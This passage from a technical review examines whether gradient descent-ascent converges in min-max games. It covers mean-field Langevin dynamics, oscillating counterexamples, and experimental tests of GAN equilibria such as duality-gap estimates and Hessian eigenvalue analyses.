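1. With high probability, random initial weights give each network a J whose smallest singular value is at least some σ₀ > 0, and σ₀ grows with the width.
2. If J changes at a rate of at most β, its smallest singular value remains at least σ₀/2 within a distance σ₀/(2β) of the initial weights. The PL condition therefore holds inside this ball.
3. Inside the ball, the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies. The potential P shrinks geometrically, and so does the length of each step. The total path length is at most a constant times √P₀, where P₀ is the initial potential.
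4. If the networks are wide enough, this path is shorter than the radius of the ball. Training therefore never leaves the region where the PL condition holds.

Training succeeds because the networks' weights start relatively close to an equilibrium and barely have to change. "From any start" here means almost any random initialisation of the prescribed kind, not every possible setting of the weights.

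The step sizes follow Yang and colleagues, except that the appendix multiplies the minimising player's step by a factor of at most ½. (One lemma there also misprints L³ as L².) The timescale ratio is therefore at least 36(L/μ_y)², whereas the players in Mourrat's example move at equal speeds. The periodic orbits in that example also circle at a distance from the saddle, while in this proof training stays close to its start and the potential falls at every step.

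The extra factor exposes a gap in the proof. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use the smaller step to shorten the path but keep the larger step's convergence rate. But smaller steps slow convergence, so the total path need not be shorter. Their calculation also omits a term for the maximising player's movement. The approach may be repairable, since the radius of the safe ball grows with the width while L/μ_y does not have to. However, the repaired proof could require a width that is a higher power of n than the theorem states.

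Even the stated width is far too large to use in practice. For n examples with d features each, the appendix's formula is proportional to n⁴/d³, which equals n³/d when n is about d². With 10,000 examples, 100 features and all other constants set to 1, this gives about 10 billion hidden units per player. If the data are not spread evenly across directions, the required width rises to n⁴, or 10¹⁶ units. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a result for ordinary minimisation that requires a width of only about n^(3/2), or a million units in this example.

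The form of K also excludes the usual GAN. In the theorem, each network processes its own fixed data and the outputs interact only through the bilinear term, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output as its input. One example by Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis treats the generator's density as its output, but the GAN objective is linear in that density rather than strongly convex, and its interaction term is not bilinear in the two outputs.

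They also studied games in which the networks have fixed random weights and the players choose the inputs, as an attacker does. In one experiment, each player chose five numbers, which a random network converted into a strategy for rock-paper-scissors. With a quadratic penalty added to the game, alternating GDA with a step size of 0.01 converged to the equilibrium, in which each player chooses each option with probability ⅓.

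### GANs solved outright

*Understanding GANs* (Feizi et al., 2017) directly analyses the whole training problem for a very simple GAN with a linear generator, Gaussian data and a quadratic transport cost. With unlimited data, the best generator reproduces the directions in which the data vary most, as principal component analysis does. The number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data if the discriminator can be any function, but almost linearly if it must be quadratic.

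A one-dimensional model with a quadratic discriminator shows how training can succeed from almost any start. Let the data have mean 0 and variance σ². The generator outputs az, where z is standard normal noise, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score vs². With a penalty on v, the game is

f(a, v) = v(σ² − a²) − v²/2,

and the GDA flow is

da/dt = 2av, dv/dt = τ(σ² − a² − v).

Now consider

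E = v²/2 + (τ/4)(a² − σ² log a²).

The rate of change of E along the flow is −τv², so E never increases. It has its minimum where v = 0 and a = σ or −σ, and it tends to infinity as a approaches 0 or either variable grows without limit. E can remain constant over time only at one of these minima. Every start with a ≠ 0 therefore leads to a generator that matches the data, whatever the timescale ratio.

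The same argument works in higher dimensions if the data have equal variance in every direction and the generator starts with an invertible square matrix. Yet the game violates the two-sided PL condition, because when v > 0 the generator can lower f without limit by increasing a. The general conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for global convergence.

In *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (2020), Lei and colleagues added a nonlinearity to the generator. Their generator multiplies Gaussian noise by a matrix, then applies an activation function to each coordinate. They proved that stochastic GDA finds a globally optimal generator of this kind with a polynomial number of steps and samples.

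Both models are much simpler than a practical GAN. A linear generator fed with Gaussian noise can produce only Gaussian data. A quadratic discriminator compares only means and covariances, so it cannot detect any other difference between real and generated data. The generator of Lei and colleagues has no hidden layer, and their analysis assumes that such a generator can produce the real data. Image GANs use deep networks for both players, and their training data do not come from a known generator.

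## Training whole distributions of players: convergence and oscillation

Many games have a mixed equilibrium but no pure one, so two single networks have no equilibrium to reach. A possible remedy is to train a distribution for each player, using a population of parameter settings. This gives the game a unique equilibrium that attracts nearby populations, but populations that start farther away can circle forever.

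### From two players to two populations

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2019) proposed training distributions of players in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their basic method, mirror descent, keeps the candidate settings fixed and raises the probability of those that perform well. In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) report that a direct implementation of this method works poorly except in low dimensions, so they let the candidate settings change.

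Each player has N *particles*, each of which is a complete parameter setting. Every particle follows its gradient against the whole opposing population, with added random noise:

dX_i = −(1/N) Σ_j ∇_x f(X_i, Y_j) dt + √(2ε) dB_i

dY_j = (1/N) Σ_i ∇_y f(X_i, Y_j) dt + √(2ε) dB′_j

B_i and B′_j are independent Brownian motions, and ε is the *temperature*, which sets the strength of the noise.

The pursuit game f = (x − y)² on [−1, 1] shows why the noise is needed. Without it, each evader moves away from the pursuers' average position. If all the evaders start to the right of all the pursuers, they end up at 1 and the pursuers gather there too, which is the same bad outcome as with single players. Noise can push some evaders back past the pursuers, and those evaders then move to −1.

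As N grows, the randomness averages out and the two populations follow a deterministic flow. If μ and ν are the densities of the x and y populations,

∂μ/∂t = ε Δμ + ∇·(μ ∇_x ∫ f dν)

∂ν/∂t = ε Δν − ∇·(ν ∇_y ∫ f dμ).

The terms with Δ spread each population out, and the others carry it along its gradient. This *mean-field* flow is gradient descent-ascent on the regularised objective

F(μ, ν) = ∫∫ f dμ dν + εH(μ) − εH(ν), where H(μ) = ∫ μ log μ.

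H is the negative entropy, which is large for concentrated distributions, so both players pay a penalty for concentrating.

### Why the regularised game has one equilibrium

The expected payoff is linear in each distribution and H is strictly convex, so each player has only one best reply to a fixed opponent, because an equal mixture of two different best replies would do better than either. In a zero-sum game, the x population from one equilibrium and the y population from another also form an equilibrium. Two equilibria with different x populations would therefore give two best replies to the same y population, which is impossible. The same argument applies to y.

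At the equilibrium (μ*, ν*), each population is spread according to its payoff:

μ*(x) ∝ exp(−(1/ε) ∫ f(x, y) dν*(y)), ν*(y) ∝ exp((1/ε) ∫ f(x, y) dμ*(x)).

In the pursuit game these formulas give μ* ∝ exp(−x²/ε) and ν* ∝ exp(y²/ε). At ε = 0.1, the pursuers form a bell curve around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the evaders are about 22,000 times as dense at the ends as in the middle. As ε falls to zero, these distributions approach the game's unregularised mixed equilibrium.

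F is thus convex-concave, but this does not guarantee that the flow converges. Its convexity applies to mixing distributions, which removes probability in one place and adds it in another, whereas the flow has to move particles through the space between. If a player's loss has two valleys, a population in one valley must cross the ridge to reach the other, even though every mixture of the two populations may have low loss.

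### The question of equal speeds

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if the flow converges, its limit is the regularised equilibrium, but they did not prove that it converges. Wang and Chizat (2024), in *Open problem*, asked whether it always converges when both players learn at the same speed and the payoffs are smooth on a torus, a space in which every coordinate wraps around. They also asked whether it converges at least when it starts near the equilibrium, and how fast.

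A positive answer was already known for high temperatures, roughly those above a constant times the largest slope of f, but so much noise can leave the equilibrium populations nearly uniform. Domingo-Enrich and Bruna had claimed a proof for all temperatures in a 2022 preprint, but they retracted it because of a mistake. Wang and Chizat noted that the mistake did not affect two sections, one proving local convergence in a special Gaussian case and the other giving a related flow that cycles. Results from 2026 confirmed what both sections had suggested.

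### Near the equilibrium, convergence is exponential

Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system*, proved that the equilibrium attracts nearby populations for every twice continuously differentiable payoff on the torus. Here "nearby" means close in W₂, the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances travelled.

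The proof shows that F curves the right way at the equilibrium even when f does not. Suppose each player has one variable, and shift every x particle from x to x + s·u(x). Write V(x) = (1/ε)∫ f dν*, so that μ* ∝ e^(−V). At s = 0, the second derivative of F in s is

ε ∫ (u′² + V″u²) dμ* = ε ∫ (u′ − V′u)² dμ*.

The left-hand side cannot be negative, even though V″ is negative where V curves downwards, because integration by parts turns it into the right-hand side, which is never negative. It is zero only if u is zero or proportional to 1/μ*. A shift proportional to 1/μ* moves particles around the circle without changing their density to first order, so it does not count as a change of strategy. The last step of this argument uses the exact form of the equilibrium, so the entropy alone is not enough.

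In the space of distributions, the equilibrium therefore behaves like a strict local Nash equilibrium. The interaction between the players cancels as it did for single players, which leaves

d/dt [W₂(μ, μ*)² + W₂(ν, ν*)²] ≤ −2λ [W₂(μ, μ*)² + W₂(ν, ν*)²]

near the equilibrium. On a torus with sides of length 1, λ can be arbitrarily close to a limit that is at least

4π² ε e^(−R/ε),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees that the distance halves about every 3,900 time units. At ε = 0.05, the guaranteed time is about 170 million units.

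Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, independently proved local exponential convergence in the χ² divergence, the average squared relative error in the density. Their rate depends on each equilibrium population's *Poincaré constant*, which is small when the population consists of well-separated clusters. Their result also covers some unbounded spaces and specifies more explicitly the neighbourhood where convergence is guaranteed. But the χ² divergence is infinite for any finite set of particles, whereas W₂ can compare such a set with a smooth density.

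On unbounded spaces the Poincaré constant can be zero, for example when the payoff grows so slowly that the equilibrium density has polynomial tails. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the equilibrium can still attract nearby populations, but only at a polynomial rate. In one dimension with tails that fall like |x|⁻⁷, their upper bound on the χ² divergence can be made to shrink almost as fast as t⁻². For some starts far out in the tails, the divergence is still at least of order t⁻³ after a long time t, so a uniform exponential rate is impossible.

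### How long a finite population stays close

The flow describes infinitely many particles. Standard estimates of the error from using only N of them grow exponentially with time, so they become useless after a time proportional to log N. For populations that start near the equilibrium, Seo and colleagues proved a much longer guarantee. Up to a time e^(θN), for some θ > 0, the expected distance from the equilibrium is at most

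C e^(−λt) × (initial distance) + C′ N^(−η),

where λ does not depend on N. The second term is an error floor that remains however long training lasts.

The proof divides time into blocks long enough for the infinite-population flow to halve its distance from the equilibrium. In each block, the probability that random fluctuations push the N particles far from this flow is at most a constant times e^(−bN), for some b > 0. Escape therefore becomes likely only after a number of blocks exponential in N. The particles do eventually escape, because the noise can carry a finite population anywhere.

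### A game in which the populations keep circling

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, showed that convergence can fail from other starts. Their payoff is

f = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12, with α ≥ 1.

When α = 1, this is a rescaled version of the zero-sum game that Letcher used in 2020. Without the coupling term αxy, each player has a *double well*, with its best positions at √3 and −√3 and a locally worst position at 0.

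For two single players without noise, the GDA flow is

dx/dt = −αy + x − x³/3, dy/dt = αx + y − y³/3.

The squared radius r² = x² + y² changes at the rate

2r² − (2/3)(x⁴ + y⁴).

Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the radius grows when 0 < r² < 3 and shrinks when r² > 6. In the ring 3 ≤ r² ≤ 6, the players circle the origin at an angular speed between α − ½ and α + ½, so they never stop. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that this ring contains exactly one cycle and that the players converge to it from every starting point except the origin.

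For large α, the players rotate so fast that r barely changes during one circuit. The average of x⁴ + y⁴ over a circle of radius r is 3r⁴/4, so inward and outward motion balance when 2r² = r⁴/2, which gives r = 2.

As in Letcher's game, the only critical point is the origin, where each player is at its local worst point. The origin is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point, so the game has no local Nash equilibrium.

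It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses √3 or −√3 with equal probability. Both averages are then zero, so the coupling has no effect on either player's choice. With entropy, the equilibrium density of each population is proportional to

exp((z²/2 − z⁴/12)/ε),

whatever the value of α. At low temperatures, each population has two clusters, one in each well.

To reach this equilibrium from a single cluster, a population has to split, but the circling motion holds it together. Let a and b be the populations' average positions. Each x particle follows

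dX = (−αb + X − X³/3) dt + √(2ε) dB,

so the particles feel the opposing population only through its average. If the x particles form a tight cluster with variance v, then approximately

½ dv/dt = (1 − a²)v + ε.

A cluster resting at a = 0 would spread and split. But on the fast cycle, a² averages about 2, so 1 − a² averages about −1 and the variance v settles near ε. At ε = 0.01, the cluster's standard deviation is only about 0.1, and its average position keeps following the noiseless cycle.

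Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that if α is large enough, and ε is small enough for that α, then populations that both start sufficiently concentrated near the cycle stay close to it forever. The theorem gives no numerical thresholds. In simulations with α = 1.5 and 500 particles per player, the populations settled into a cycle at ε = 0.25 but appeared to converge at ε = 0.5. Each run lasted 20 time units, or roughly three to six turns of the noiseless cycle.

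Seo and colleagues transferred the example to the torus by replacing x and y with L sin(x/L) and L sin(y/L) for a large L, which answers the 2024 question in its original setting. The modified game also satisfies the local theorem's assumptions, so its equilibrium still attracts nearby populations while others circle.

These cycles also show that entropy does not guarantee convergence. Against a fixed opponent, each population would converge to its unique best reply from any start, because F satisfies an infinite-dimensional version of the two-sided PL condition. But the populations can still cycle when both adapt, as single players do in Mourrat's earlier counterexample.

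### Changes that restore convergence

One remedy is to let one player learn faster. Ma and Ying (2022), in *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games*, studied the extreme case in which the y population is always at its best reply. The x population then minimises

ε log ∫ exp((1/ε) ∫ f dμ) dy + εH(μ),

which is strictly convex in μ and falls along the flow. For smooth payoffs on a compact space without edges, the flow converges to the equilibrium from any start and at any temperature. In practice, the y particles take many noisy steps for each step of the x particles.

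*Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Lu, 2022) proved that, on tori and on compact spaces with positive curvature, a large enough finite timescale ratio τ guarantees exponential convergence from any start with finite initial error. The proof adapts the potential that Yang and colleagues used for single players. A small enough τ also works, because either player can be the fast one.

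The ratio in the proof grows like e^(M/ε)/ε², where M is the largest absolute value of f. With M = 1, lowering the temperature ε from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 600. This ratio is sufficient but may be much larger than necessary.

Averaging over time is another remedy, but averaging the populations after training is not enough. In the double-well game with large α and almost no noise, each player's population, averaged over a cycle, is that of a point moving steadily around a circle of radius 2. The point's average position is zero, as at the equilibrium, but it spends too much time away from the bottoms of the wells. The averaged populations have a duality gap of 0.5, compared with zero at the mixed equilibrium.

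The average has to be used during training. Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetric Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, trained each population against a weighted average of all the opponent's past populations. If the opponent has been circling, its past positions largely cancel, which weakens the force that drives the cycle. Wang and Chizat report that this flow converges for weights proportional to t^r with any fixed r > −1. Kim and colleagues also proposed a method with an inner and an outer loop, and the outer loop converges linearly without averaging, according to *Convergence of MFL-SDA for Distributional Minimax Optimization* (2025). Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, studied averaged gradients in games with more players.

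At a fixed temperature, all these methods reach the equilibrium of the regularised game, not that of the original game. *Annealing* removes this difference by slowly lowering the temperature. Lu proved that annealing combined with separate timescales drives the original game's duality gap to zero, provided the temperature falls only logarithmically with time. On a schedule proportional to 1/log t, halving the temperature requires squaring the elapsed time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

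### The size of the basin and the cost in high dimension

Nobody knows how large the equilibrium's basin of attraction is in general. Seo and colleagues obtain their neighbourhood partly through a compactness argument, which doesn't give its size. Wang and Chizat give a more explicit neighbourhood, but it is still only part of the true basin. For the double-well game, nobody has proved at what temperature the cycle disappears or which starting populations lead to it. It is also unknown whether a finite population, which eventually escapes from both the equilibrium and the cycle, spends most of its time near one of them.

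An accurate equilibrium can be very slow to reach. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues calculated how low the temperature ε must be for the regularised equilibrium to have a duality gap of at most δ in the original game. If each player has one variable on a circle of length 1, and f has range 1 and slope at most 2, their bound for δ = 0.1 is ε ≈ 0.0038. At that temperature, the guaranteed local rate of convergence is about 10⁻¹¹⁵. In d dimensions, the required temperature is lower by a factor of roughly d.

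Methods may converge much faster than these worst-case bounds on particular games, but no method can be fast on every game. If f does not depend on y, finding the unregularised equilibrium means finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function, which is intractable in general.

The number of particles needed is another obstacle. The error floor scales as N^(−η), where N is the number of particles. If each player has d variables, η is ¼ for d ≤ 3 and 1/d for d > 4. With 100 variables, halving the floor therefore takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many particles. Seo and colleagues showed that the exponent cannot be improved for d > 4, because even the best placement of N points leaves an error of order N^(−1/d).

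However, W₂ may be too strict a measure in practice. Arora and colleagues' bound on finite mixtures implies that a population of polynomial size can have a small duality gap even if it is far from the equilibrium density in W₂. But the particle theorem does not show that noisy gradient training finds such a population.

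## What experiments on trained networks show

Theory cannot predict where a given GAN's training will settle, if it settles at all. The most direct tests on trained networks date from 2018 to 2021, when image generators were much smaller than they are now.

### Freezing the discriminator

In 2020 Farnia and Ozdaglar added an experiment to their non-existence theorems. They trained three kinds of GAN: a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, WGAN-GP, and the original GAN with spectral normalisation. They trained each kind separately on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (photographs of faces), for 200,000 generator steps per run. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more steps. In all six runs the objective fell quickly from the start, and the generated images lost their quality completely.

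At a local Nash equilibrium, no small change to the generator should lower the objective, so the immediate fall in the objective is evidence that the final generator and discriminator were not at one. Ruined images alone would be weaker evidence, because a realizable GAN has an equilibrium where the discriminator is constant, and all generators, even very bad ones, do equally well against a constant discriminator.

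The test has a weakness, however, because its steps are not small. Most of the runs used Adam, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however small the gradient, as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. At a typical learning rate of 0.0002, 10,000 steps can move a weight by about 2. Suppose a Wasserstein Dirac-GAN stops with the generator exactly on the data and the discriminator's slope at 0.01 instead of 0. Adam would then move the generator about 2 units away from the data, and the objective would fall by 0.02, although the players started within 0.01 of a Nash equilibrium. So the test cannot distinguish a pair that has settled at a non-Nash point from one still circling close to an equilibrium. Passing the test would not prove that a pair is at an equilibrium either, since 10,000 gradient steps may not reach a better generator that exists, and the test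 does not check whether the discriminator could improve by deviating.

In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) trained a spectrally normalised GAN on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and repeated the test. The generator again reached a lower loss while its images deteriorated. They also examined the generator's matrix of second derivatives, which does not depend on the length of a step. Its largest eigenvalues by magnitude included both positive and negative ones, whereas a local Nash equilibrium allows no negative ones. The size of the negative eigenvalues matters because all the generator's second derivatives are zero at the equilibrium of a GAN that can match its data, so a generator and discriminator that have almost converged may show small eigenvalues of either sign.

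### Rotation and saddle points in trained GANs

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) asked whether real GANs rotate around the points where training ends, as the small models do, and whether those points are local Nash equilibria. They trained the non-saturating GAN and WGAN-GP on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10.

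They devised the *path-angle* to detect rotation. It is measured along a straight line through weight space that runs from the initial weights to the best weights found in training, and a little beyond. At each point on the line, the measurement is the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction in which the gradients push the two players. If the end point attracts without rotation, the cosine is 1 before the end point and −1 beyond it. If the players only circle, the cosine is close to 0 because the push is almost at right angles to the line. The exception is near the end point, where the line narrowly misses the centre of the rotation and runs along one of the small circles around it. In the game f = xy, a line that misses the equilibrium by a distance d has a cosine of size d/√(s² + d²) at a distance s from the point on the line closest to the equilibrium, which gives a narrow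 bump of height 1.

Every GAN in the study showed such a bump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the cosine also changed sign, which indicates attraction combined with rotation. Many of the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian had large imaginary parts, which also indicates rotation. For the non-saturating GAN, these eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, as in the Dirac-GAN without a penalty. For WGAN-GP, they spread well into the stable side. The Dirac-GAN does not predict this, because WGAN-GP never converges in that model.

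Berard and colleagues then examined the second derivatives of each player's loss with respect to its own weights. The generator was always at a saddle rather than a local minimum, so some small changes to its weights would have lowered its loss. Its images still scored well. In the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle too. If both gradients were close enough to zero, the discriminator's saddle rules out even a local minimax point, which requires the discriminator to be a local best reply.

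A small game shows how a saddle can hold the generator in place. The generator has two weights and the discriminator has one, φ, and each player minimises its own loss:

L_G = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²

L_D = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9).

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0 both players' gradients vanish, but the generator is at a saddle point and would gain by changing θ₁. When it does, the discriminator changes φ, which rotates the saddle until moving in the same direction makes the generator worse off. With equal learning rates, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so the players spiral back to the saddle point. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre if the saddle turns fast enough.

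The evidence that these end points are not local Nash equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they are stable. One clearly negative eigenvalue of the Hessian of a player's loss is enough to rule out a local minimum. Stability depends on every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest ones.

They also computed the Jacobian as if both players learned at the same rate, but in training they did not. For the non-saturating GAN on MNIST, the discriminator's learning rate was a quarter of the generator's, and WGAN-GP took five discriminator steps for every generator step. The ratio of the players' timescales can determine whether a non-Nash point attracts, so the computed eigenvalues may not describe the actual training dynamics. This might be why a few end points appeared unstable although their images were about as good as the rest. The finding about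 Nash equilibria is unaffected, because the signs of each player's own second derivatives do not depend on learning rates.

The results also depended on the optimiser. On the Gaussian mixture, the extragradient method converged but plain gradient descent did not. On images, Adam sometimes stopped at unstable points, so the main results come from ExtraAdam, which adds an extragradient look-ahead to Adam.

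### The duality gap as a monitor

Neither network's loss reliably shows whether a GAN is improving, because each depends on a changing opponent. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking the duality gap instead. They estimate it by subtracting the lowest value that a retrained generator can reach, as in the frozen-discriminator test, from the *worst-case loss*, the highest value that a retrained discriminator can reach against the frozen generator. Each retrained copy starts from the current weights and takes a fixed number of steps, for example 150 in the CIFAR-10 comparison. To avoid biasing the estimate, Grnarova and colleagues used separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and computing the gap.

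If both players could be any functions, the gap would be at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data, so a gap of zero would mean a perfect generator. If each copy comes only within ε of a true best response, the estimated gap is at least the divergence minus 2ε, so a small estimate is evidence of a good generator only when ε is small.

On three synthetic datasets with 8, 20 and 25 clusters, stable runs covered every cluster and ended with gaps of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.03. Unstable runs covered at most three clusters and ended with gaps of 13, 1.2 and 12. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

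| GAN | FID | Estimated gap | Correlation of gap with FID | Correlation of worst-case loss with FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The gap ranked the four GANs in the same order as FID did and took 27 seconds to compute, compared with 120 for FID. It also works on data other than photographs. For simulated maps of matter in the universe, its correlation with errors in the power spectrum was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for FID. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that the weak correlation for the unregularised GAN may mean its generator was improving while its discriminator got worse.

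A measure that tracks image quality well may not show that training has found an equilibrium, and vice versa. In the Wasserstein GAN example with σ = 2, the best generator and its best discriminator have an infinite duality gap, even though the generator's worst-case loss is 0.80, the lowest possible. The worst-case loss, which is one of the two terms in the duality gap, is therefore a safer measure of a generator than the full gap.

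Because the searches are imperfect, the estimate tends to be too low. When Grnarova and colleagues lengthened the search from 500 to 2,000 steps on one of the synthetic datasets, the estimate rose from 0.014 to 0.06 for one good GAN and from 10.8 to 13.7 for a collapsed one. The ranking of the five GANs tested did not change. On one-dimensional Gaussian data, where a grid search can find the generator's best response, the quick estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the result of the thorough search.

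Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, identified a more serious bias. A gradient search that starts at a stationary point has no gradient to follow, so the estimated gap there is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium. In the pursuit game, for example, when both players stand at 1, the estimate is 0, but the true gap is 4 because the evader could raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by moving to −1.

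In experiments by Sidheekh and colleagues, the standard estimate of the duality gap stayed close to zero even when GANs collapsed or diverged. This conflicts with the large gaps that Grnarova and colleagues saw in failed runs. The difference may depend on whether the failed networks were still changing or had settled at a bad point. To fix the estimate, Sidheekh and colleagues added small random changes to the copied weights before each search. The new estimate settled at clearly positive values in failed runs and stayed near zero in successful ones. However, its value depends on the size of the random changes, and larger changes raise it even in successful runs.

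The low gaps measured for successful runs are hard to reconcile with the saddle points that Berard and colleagues found. Both studies tested WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, and a perturbed search should escape from a saddle. One possible explanation is that 400 search steps gained too little to be visible next to the gap of a diverged run. Another is that Sidheekh and colleagues measured the gap with the original GAN objective even when the networks were trained with a different one, as Grnarova and colleagues did when they compared GANs on CIFAR-10. For a Wasserstein GAN, that gap describes a different game from the one used in training.

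In 2021 Sidheekh and colleagues adapted the duality gap to GANs that have no Nash equilibrium. Their *proximal duality gap* is zero at every proximal equilibrium. In the second-order Wasserstein example with generator N(0, 1) and discriminator x²/4, the ordinary gap is infinite, while the proximal gap with λ = 1 is zero. A proximal gap of zero is a weaker result when λ is small, because the discriminator can then adjust more freely.

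### What adversarial flow models needed

R3GAN, which used convolutional networks, revived interest in GANs that train without a pretrained teacher. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Flow Models* that the same approach fails with a standard transformer. They trained a small model on ImageNet at 256 × 256 with R3GAN's relativistic loss and both gradient penalties, working in the compressed representation of a pretrained autoencoder. After 20 epochs, the FID was between 172 and 178 at every penalty strength they tried, and they describe these runs as divergent.

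Their remedy gives the generator an additional loss,

λ E[‖G(z) − z‖²]/n,

where n is the number of dimensions of both the noise z and the output. It rewards the generator for moving each noise vector as little as possible. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary GAN training is unstable partly because infinitely many generators match the data equally well, so the generator keeps drifting among them. Of all those generators, only one minimises the average squared distance moved. On one-dimensional data, their method learned the same mapping from every initialisation, while ordinary GANs learned different ones. With a suitable λ, the FID of the small ImageNet model after 20 epochs fell to about 54.

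Drift may not be the whole explanation. The local theory of gradient penalties already allows for a whole family of equivalent equilibria, so having many good generators need not prevent convergence. The failed runs were also nowhere near a good generator, where that theory applies. The Dirac-GAN suggests a second reason why the new loss helps, which is that it damps the generator. Take the Wasserstein version, with a penalty γ on the discriminator and a noise value of 1:

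dθ/dt = −ψ − 2λ(θ − 1), dψ/dt = θ − γψ.

The Jacobian has trace −2λ − γ and determinant 1 + 2λγ, so any positive λ makes the players converge, even when γ = 0. But they converge to θ = 2λγ/(1 + 2λγ) instead of 0, where the data are. With γ = 1, the error is 0.29 at λ = 0.2 and 0.02 at λ = 0.01.

The real networks showed a similar trade-off. After 100 epochs, the small model's FID was 29.4 with λ fixed at 0.2 and 8.5 when Lin and colleagues gradually lowered λ to 0.01. Gradient penalties alone stabilise the Dirac-GAN, so it cannot explain why the transformers needed the extra loss.

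Several further changes helped late in training. Lin and colleagues kept a running average of the generator's weights, which performed much better than the current weights. When the average stopped improving, they began copying it back into the generator after every epoch. When training stalled again, they replaced the discriminator with a hand-picked earlier version. In the largest standard model without guidance (an extra training signal from a classifier), the FID fell from 5.88 to 3.98 during this phase. They also lowered the learning rate and λ then, so it is unknown how much each change contributed.

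Lin and colleagues found that optimistic updates and unequal learning rates, two remedies with good theoretical support, did not help. Averaging weights worked very well, although it has no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

Lin and colleagues' 28-layer generator reached an FID of 2.38 with guidance and one pass through the network per image. The best comparable one-step model trained without an opponent, AlphaFlow, reached 2.81, though Lin and colleagues used 1.88 times as much training compute. StyleGAN-XL, which works directly on pixels, did slightly better than the 28-layer generator, at 2.30. Lin and colleagues' 56-layer and 112-layer generators reached 2.08 and 1.94.

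Lin and colleagues report each model's scores from the epoch with its best FID. Image quality can peak while the weights are still changing, so these scores do not show that the players had converged.

### The measurements that are missing

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start by observing that simple gradient methods often converge when neural networks play against each other. The GAN experiments only partly support this. Training often approaches a stationary point, rotating as linearised theory predicts, but the points it reaches are mostly not local Nash equilibria. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's convergence theorem does not cover the usual GAN, so it neither conflicts with these experiments nor explains why GANs produce good images.

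The evidence for R3GAN and adversarial flow models consists of image scores and signs of visible instability, which are not enough to identify the kind of point training reached. Network size alone does not prevent better measurements, because the method Berard and colleagues used never stores a full matrix of second derivatives. It needs only the matrix's products with vectors, which take little compute. The same method could find the most negative eigenvalue of a modern generator's matrix of second derivatives. It could also find the Jacobian eigenvalue with the largest real part, provided the calculation includes the learning rates and Adam's per-weight rescaling. Testing for a local minimax point would take more work, because it also requires solving a linear system in the discriminator's weights.

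All of these experiments concern GANs. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also include debates between large language models among the games that neural networks play. A rising win rate or safety score in such a game would leave the same question open as a falling FID, because a new opponent trained against the frozen model might still beat it. If the game is zero-sum, retraining each side in turn against a frozen copy of the other would give at least a lower bound on the duality gap.
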